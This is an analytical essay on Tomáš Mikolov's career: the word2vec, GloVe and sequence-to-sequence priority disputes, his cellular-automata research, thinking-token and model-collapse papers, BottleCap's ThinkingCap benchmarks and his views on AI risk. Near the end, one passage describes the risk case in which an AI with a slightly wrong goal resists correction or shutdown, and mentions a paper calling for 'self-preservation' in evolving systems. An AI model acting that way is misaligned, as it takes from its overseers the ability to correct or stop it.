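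The outcome, at least, is well supported, because the second word2vec paper lists the first as an ICLR workshop paper. Mikolov doesn't count a workshop paper as a publication. He also said that Google at first refused to let him release the code because it saw the code as a competitive advantage, and that interest grew quickly only after the release in about August 2013. The project's recorded release date is 29 July, close to the date he remembered. His account is the only source for Google's reasons.

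Mikolov also said that the main idea of word2vec came from his master's thesis, in which he had trained one small network to learn word vectors and a second to predict text from them. The first word2vec paper, published in 2013, ten years before the award, described its models as a direct extension of that work. It also cited related models by David Rumelhart's group from 1986 and Elman from 1990, so Mikolov was not claiming to have invented word vectors.

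### GloVe

Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning published GloVe, a rival method, at Stanford in 2014. It first counts how often words occur together in the whole text, then fits vectors to the logarithms of those counts. They wrote in their abstract, which Colyer (2016) quoted in *GloVe*, that it outperformed other models on analogies, word similarity and recognising names. Mikolov complained after the award that the three researchers had "copied many tricks" from word2vec.

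Socher replied publicly on 16 December 2023. He called the award well deserved but found the complaint hard to understand, because the GloVe paper cites Mikolov seven times. He also defended using overall counts as a clever idea that made the method easier to scale.

Both men have a point. Word2vec came out more than a year earlier, and GloVe's developers tested their method on Mikolov's analogy questions and used his software for comparison. The two methods are also close mathematically. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* treats them as variants of one approach, in which the product of two word vectors has to fit statistics on how often the words occur together. But building on earlier work and citing it is normal in research, and GloVe's use of co-occurrence counts from the whole body of text was a real difference.

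Mikolov has a better case on performance. When Levy, Goldberg and Dagan trained both methods on the same Wikipedia text, skip-gram beat GloVe on every task, contradicting the results in the GloVe paper. GloVe was still very influential, and in 2024 the ACL, the main association for research on language and computing, gave its paper a Test-of-Time award.

### Sequence-to-sequence learning

Mikolov's more serious complaint was about sequence-to-sequence learning, in which one neural network reads a sentence and another generates a new one, such as its translation. Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Le published their version in September 2014, after Mikolov had left for Facebook. In the 2023 post, he wrote that he had thought of the idea before he joined Google Brain. He planned to train a neural language model on pairs of sentences and have it generate the translation after reading the original.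 He said that he had discussed the idea with Sutskever and Le, and that they "forgot to mention" him in their acknowledgements.

Some of this is easy to believe. By his own account, Mikolov had been generating text with neural language models since 2007. His 2012 model with Zweig let an extra input guide the prediction, and later researchers cited it as an example of the kind of model that sequence-to-sequence systems use. Le had been at Google Brain since about April 2011, as he recalled in *Andrew Ng with Quoc Le*, and the three men's 2013 paper on dictionaries shows that they worked on translation together.

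The 2014 paper cited Mikolov's work on recurrent language models and their use in translation. His complaint is about private conversations, so the citations don't answer it, and his post doesn't prove what he said in them. Other groups were also working on the idea. Nal Kalchbrenner and Phil Blunsom published a neural translation model in 2013 that turned a whole sentence into a vector and generated a translation from it. Kyunghyun Cho, Bengio and others presented a similar two-network design in June 2014.

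Even if Mikolov suggested the idea, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le had to make it work on long sentences at a large scale. They used LSTMs, recurrent networks with a better memory than his simple ones. Their 2014 paper was one of two winners listed in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards* (Belgrave, Fan and colleagues, 2024). Mikolov's claim to have had the idea early is plausible, but only emails, code or notes from the time could show whether his idea shaped the paper.

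## Simulations, company tests and public statements since the return to Prague

When Mikolov came to Prague in 2020, he wanted to create AI the way nature created intelligence, by letting a simple system grow more complex without giving it a fixed goal. His RICAIP profile compares this to the gradual evolution of complex life on Earth.

Evolutionary algorithms make random changes to a solution and keep the ones that improve its score. Mikolov told TU Delft in 2023 that he didn't consider this real evolution. He thought such programs only optimise by chance and soon stagnate. He preferred the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. It has no goal and no randomness, but new patterns still arise.

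### A kindergarten for machines

The plan goes back to his Facebook years. *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015) proposed a "kindergarten" for AI, in which a program called the Learner moves around a simple grid world with walls, water and objects such as apples. All interaction is through text. A scripted Teacher sets tasks and gives rewards of 1 or −1. The Learner might first have to find an apple, then bring it home, then bring home one apple and two bananas. By the last task it should already know how to search, carry and count, so it should need only one example to combine these skills.

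They thought no existing method could learn this way, because none could store skills in a long-term memory and combine them. They had no concrete design for a machine that could, but they argued that it should be able to represent any algorithm and add new units as it learned. They said cellular automata, such as the Game of Life, already had many of these properties. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019) criticised the roadmap for lacking concrete suggestions on some critical elements, which seems fair.

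Some predictions in "A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence" have held up well. Mikolov and his co-authors expected people to program computers by describing what they want in ordinary language. They also imagined an assistant that looks up the distance to the shops and suggests that an elderly woman walk there for exercise. Current AI agents can do both. To illustrate the limits of 2015 systems, they wrote that a speech recogniser would never translate speech just because someone told it to. General models that accept audio now do this on request. But these models learned mainly from enormous amounts of human text, rather than starting in the simulated environment the paper proposed.

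### Scoring patterns in a grid

The roadmap relied on a teacher and rewards. In *Evolving Structures in Complex Systems* (2019), Cisneros, Sivic and Mikolov dropped both and looked for cellular automata that become more complex by themselves.

In the simplest kind, the cells form a row and each is black or white. At every step, a cell's new colour depends on its old colour and those of its two neighbours. One such rule makes a cell black if exactly one of its neighbours was black. Writing 1 for black and starting from a single black cell gives

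0001000

0010100

0100010

1010101

On a wider row, this grows into a pattern of nested triangles. Three cells can have 2³ = 8 combinations of colours, and a rule assigns a result to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, few enough for people to look at them all. On a flat grid with three colours, where a cell depends on the 3 × 3 square around it, the number of rules has more than 9,000 digits, so the researchers needed a way to pick out interesting ones automatically.

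They first tried compressing the grid with the method used for zip files. A repetitive pattern compresses to almost nothing, and random noise hardly compresses. Interesting patterns fall in between, but so do patterns in which disorder is slowly spreading.

Their better method used a small neural network. It learns to guess each cell from the surrounding cells at time T, and its loss L measures how badly it guesses. The same network, without further training, then guesses the cells of the grid τ steps later. The score is

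μ = L(T) / L(T + τ)

If the loss rises from 0.50 to 0.55, the score is 0.91, so what the network learned about the early patterns still mostly applies. If the loss rises from 0.10 to 0.80, the score is 0.125, because a simple pattern has changed into something the network can't predict.

To test this, the researchers generated 500 three-colour rules at random and labelled 46 as interesting because they could see non-trivial structures in them. The ten top-scoring rules were all among the 46, and the top 100 included 41 of them. The network's average precision was 0.54, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one would score about 0.1. A simpler method based on counting scored no higher than 0.10, which is no better than chance.

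The network was less impressive at sorting rules into interesting and uninteresting. It was right 95.3% of the time, but calling every rule uninteresting would be right 90% of the time, a difference of only eight rules on the 150-rule test set. The researchers also chose this formula over others because it did best on their experimental data, which probably makes it look slightly better than it is.

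They then used the score to search through thousands of new rules. From the 20 or 30 highest-scoring ones, they picked out examples with gliders (small shapes that travel across the grid) and with cell-like structures that copy themselves. The Game of Life ranked in the top 1%, excluding runs that froze.

None of this is evidence of intelligence. The patterns have no task to perform and nothing to learn, and the score measures only whether local structure persists. A grid that freezes can score 1, because the two losses are equal. Cisneros and his co-authors wrote only that evolving systems "could be a step towards AGI", meaning AI with general abilities. They have not shown that growing complexity leads to a useful skill.

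### The Prague group

Mikolov continued this research in Prague with Cisneros, Hudcová and Kruszewski. Their papers up to 2022 include work on classifying cellular automata and on a simulated chemistry in which self-reproducing structures emerge. Mikolov and Richard Socher were co-authors of a survey of large language models released in February 2024, two months after their public dispute over GloVe.

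The group has kept publishing without Mikolov, whom CIIRC CTU still lists as its head. CIIRC CTU's list of the group's publications has ten entries for 2025 and none for 2026. Jan Hůla co-authored eight, on subjects such as logic problems, scheduling and a Czech benchmark for language models. Hudcová co-authored the other two, which continue the work on cellular automata and self-replication.

### Two papers with David Herel

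Language models used to be bad at calculations such as 56 × 37. In *Thinking Tokens for Language Modeling*, Herel and Mikolov (2024) pointed out that people can't do this calculation instantly either, and suggested giving the model more time. They inserted a blank marker after every word so that the network would run another round of computation before predicting the next real word.

Herel and Mikolov tried this on a small LSTM, and its overall scores didn't improve. With one marker per word, perplexity stayed at 19.8 on a set of maths questions and rose from 76.8 to 82.4 on Wikipedia text. With three markers, perplexity was worse on all four datasets. They suspected that the network was forgetting what came before the markers.

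As positive evidence, they presented selected sentences on which the markers helped. For "What is the remainder when 8922293 is divided by 263? 18", perplexity fell from 16.8 to 13.1. But the probabilities for each word in their appendix show that nearly all of this improvement came from the word "remainder" and the number 8922293. Both are part of the question, and no calculation could predict them. The probability of the correct answer, 18, fell from 2.0% to 1.9%, so the example doesn't show that the markers helped the network calculate. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2024) later examined why the method underperforms in practice.

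Extra thinking did become central to AI, but through reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The units of this text are now usually called thinking tokens. To multiply 56 by 37, such a model can write that 50 × 37 = 1,850 and 6 × 37 = 222, then add the two to get 2,072. With blank markers, the network would have to keep the 1,850 in its internal state instead. Today's reasoning models can do far harder mathematics.

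The other paper, *Collapse of Self-trained Language Models* (Herel and Mikolov, 2024), studied models that learn from their own writing. Mikolov's early networks had improved by continuing to learn from real text during a test. Herel and Mikolov had GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, repeatedly generate a passage and then train on it. It got steadily worse at predicting real text. In one run it was repeating a phrase about the "final" release by step 100, and it had collapsed completely by step 133. The collapse came sooner with higher learning rates and with larger models, in a range from about 100 million to 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights).

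Herel and Mikolov warned that this could become a serious problem as the web fills with AI-written text. Other researchers had described such a collapse in 2023. Herel and Mikolov's experiment was close to a worst case, since nobody checked the passages or mixed in fresh human text. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), Guo, Wu and Yiu trained two larger models on their own output for ten generations. One measure of linguistic structure rose, then fell. Keeping only text that worked for a task preserved the structure, while filtering at random did not. The danger seems to come much more from training on unchecked output than from synthetic text itself.

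### BottleCap AI and the ThinkingCap models

Reasoning models often think for longer than they need to. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) found that words such as "wait" can get a model stuck rechecking the same work. *TuringSpace* (2026) compared ten models on interactive visual puzzles, and those that used more thinking tokens tended to do worse. GPT-6 Astra, the best of them, used 319 thinking tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 used 24,015 and solved only 32%.

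BottleCap AI, which Mikolov runs with Jaroslav Beck and Herel on a $7.5 million seed round, is trying to cut this waste. Its ThinkingCap models are modified versions of free models from larger companies. The first, based on Alibaba's Qwen, came out in summer 2026. Sedlák reports in *Český AI model od Mikolova a Becka má přes 300 tisíc stažení* that it soon passed 300,000 downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. By the company's own measurements, a second Qwen version used 37% fewer thinking tokens and lost 0.86 percentage points of accuracy. By late October, the company had also released versions of Nvidia's Nemotron, another Qwen model and Google's Gemma.

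BottleCap also sells Pro versions with larger savings and develops two apps, AI Scan and Pulse, as Sedlák reported in *Mikolov a Beck vylepšili umělou inteligenci Googlu*.

The Gemma version is the fifth in the series, and its test results are in BottleCap AI's *ThinkingCap* (2026). The company ran the original and modified models on the same questions from twelve benchmarks, with the same software and settings. It repeated the runs with different random seeds and averaged the results. These are seven of the twelve benchmarks and the overall average:

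| Benchmark | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, ThinkingCap | Change in thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (contest maths) | 86.2% | 86.7% | −39.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.0% | 77.0% | −27.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 79.9% | 79.0% | −44.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 84.6% | 84.6% | −49.1% |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 64.6% | 60.6% | −59.3% |
| LongBench v2 (long documents) | 59.4% | 60.9% | −69.1% |
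| IFBench (following instructions) | 76.8% | 78.7% | −13.7% |
| Average of all twelve | 75.18% | 75.03% | −38.9% |

The average loss is 0.15 percentage points, and on eight of the benchmarks the difference is within the normal variation between runs. The most important exception is AA-LCR, where the four-point loss could be a real problem for someone who uses the model to read long documents. Without that benchmark, average accuracy would have risen by about 0.2 points. The modified model also got stuck in loops in 0.8% of responses, down from 3.6%.

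This is a good result if it holds up. Reducing a model's thinking usually lowers its scores more than this. According to *Exstill* (2026), GLM-5.3 loses about three points on a coding benchmark when it uses a third fewer tokens. BottleCap's comparison looks fair, and the company reported its worst result. But all of these figures come from BottleCap, which sells the Pro version, and the Czech news reports only repeat them. Outside researchers could check them fairly easily, since anyone can download both models. BottleCap also wanted to leave the model's safety behaviour unchanged, but none of the twelve benchmarks measures that.

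In September 2026, Jarvis AI's *Beck a Mikolov zrychlili lokální AI* reported that a ThinkingCap model uses half as many reasoning tokens and answers up to ten times faster. Halving the tokens should make answers about twice as fast, so the tenfold figure can only describe exceptional cases.

### Progress and hype

In a 2018 television interview summarised in *Czech AI Celebrity Tomáš Mikolov on DV TV!* (Tyl, 2018), Mikolov said that AI was still far off and that researchers were perhaps doing it all wrong. He defined AI as a computer that can communicate like a human. He was waiting for a breakthrough idea and didn't believe small, steady improvements would be enough.

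By that definition AI largely exists now, since chatbots hold long conversations in ordinary language. He was partly right about the breakthrough, but the transformer already existed when he gave the interview, and much of the later progress came from the steady improvement and scaling that he doubted.

In the TU Delft interview he also said that deep learning rose mainly because researchers had worked out how to use the algorithms, disputing the usual explanation that computers got faster and datasets larger. As evidence, he said that his recurrent network code would have beaten the other methods of the 1990s even on hardware and data from that time. This may be true of small networks, but his largest networks of 2010 took weeks to train on computers much faster than those of the 1990s, and their advantage grew with the amount of text.

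Mikolov complained about hype, saying that a few famous researchers lead masses of junior ones until the field starts to look like "some sort of a cult". He thought generative adversarial networks, which make images by setting two networks against each other, were incredibly over-hyped. He had similar doubts about latent Dirichlet allocation, a topic-modelling method he had used himself in 2012. He still supported sharing code, although he admitted that it encourages students to make small changes to other people's models instead of trying their own ideas.

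### The danger of building AI and of not building it

At a Prague conference in 2018, Mikolov suggested that not developing AI would be far riskier than developing it. History of Data Science's *Tomas Mikolov Artificial Intelligence Jedi* gives two reasons: humanity already faces catastrophes, some of its own making, and machines can make people smarter. In the 2015 roadmap, Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni had said they expected AI to be a tool that extends human reasoning, and thought that science fiction had distorted people's idea of it. They accepted that people might misuse AI, but called any discussion of whether it would be friendly premature, because machines would need years, if not decades, to compete with humans.

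Mikolov still doesn't seem to see AI as a threat. After a January 2024 podcast, the host Čestmír Strakatý summed up his view as "AI is not a threat", according to CIIRC CTU's *Tomáš Mikolov in podcast of Čestmír Strakatý*. Later that year Mikolov appeared in Prague with Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. Krutský wrote in *Tomáš Mikolov in a conversation with Rich Sutton* that both men criticised Geoffrey Hinton, who had just won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, for his warnings about AI. They also wondered whether AI was any different from earlier technological progress.

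The strongest argument on Hinton's side is that AI may be different because it can pursue goals of its own. Developers train the system rather than writing these goals by hand, and they check how it behaves in the situations they think to test. A system with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to stop people from correcting it or switching it off, since either would keep it from reaching the goal. If it were also better at planning than people, they might not get another chance to correct it.

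Mikolov's comparison doesn't resolve this. People can also build AI more slowly and with better checks, and AI can help find drugs or raise crop yields without having open-ended goals. Krutský similarly questioned Sutton's optimism, asking whether anyone can know, without weighing the risks against the benefits, that the net effect of greater intelligence will be positive.

Mikolov's research also fits badly with the idea of AI as a mere tool. Cisneros and his co-authors wrote that an evolving system with the potential for intelligence should have "the property of self-preservation". In a grid of coloured cells this only means that a pattern lasts, but self-preservation in a capable machine is one of the main worries of people like Hinton. The paper mentions guiding such evolution in a useful direction but gives no method for doing so.

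Mikolov makes a good case against deciding never to build advanced AI. The claim that there was plenty of time to discuss the danger looks much weaker now. Eleven years after the roadmap, even a small free model like Gemma scores 86% on a hard mathematics contest.

### Money for research

Mikolov has been more consistent about funding than about almost anything else. In 2023 he compared students competing with technology giants to Olympic runners racing against people on bicycles. He proposed conference tracks in which every model must train within a fixed number of hours on a standard machine. He admitted that richer groups could still use their computers to search for the best settings beforehand.

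According to Strakatý in 2024, Mikolov was rather disappointed with his return to Czech science and thought that Europe and the Czech Republic were "tragically lagging behind". With Sutton that autumn, Mikolov contrasted Europe's funding with funding in the United States and China. CIIRC CTU reported that when he accepted his prize at the AI Awards in November, he said the Czech Republic had top talent but still too little money for AI projects, and called for changes to education and to support for science.

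Public money paid for some of his group's work, including the 2019 paper on cellular automata, which acknowledges a European Research Council grant and EU structural funds. That paper needed only small networks and simple grids. Training a large language model costs far more, and Mikolov has turned to private investors for his current work on these models.
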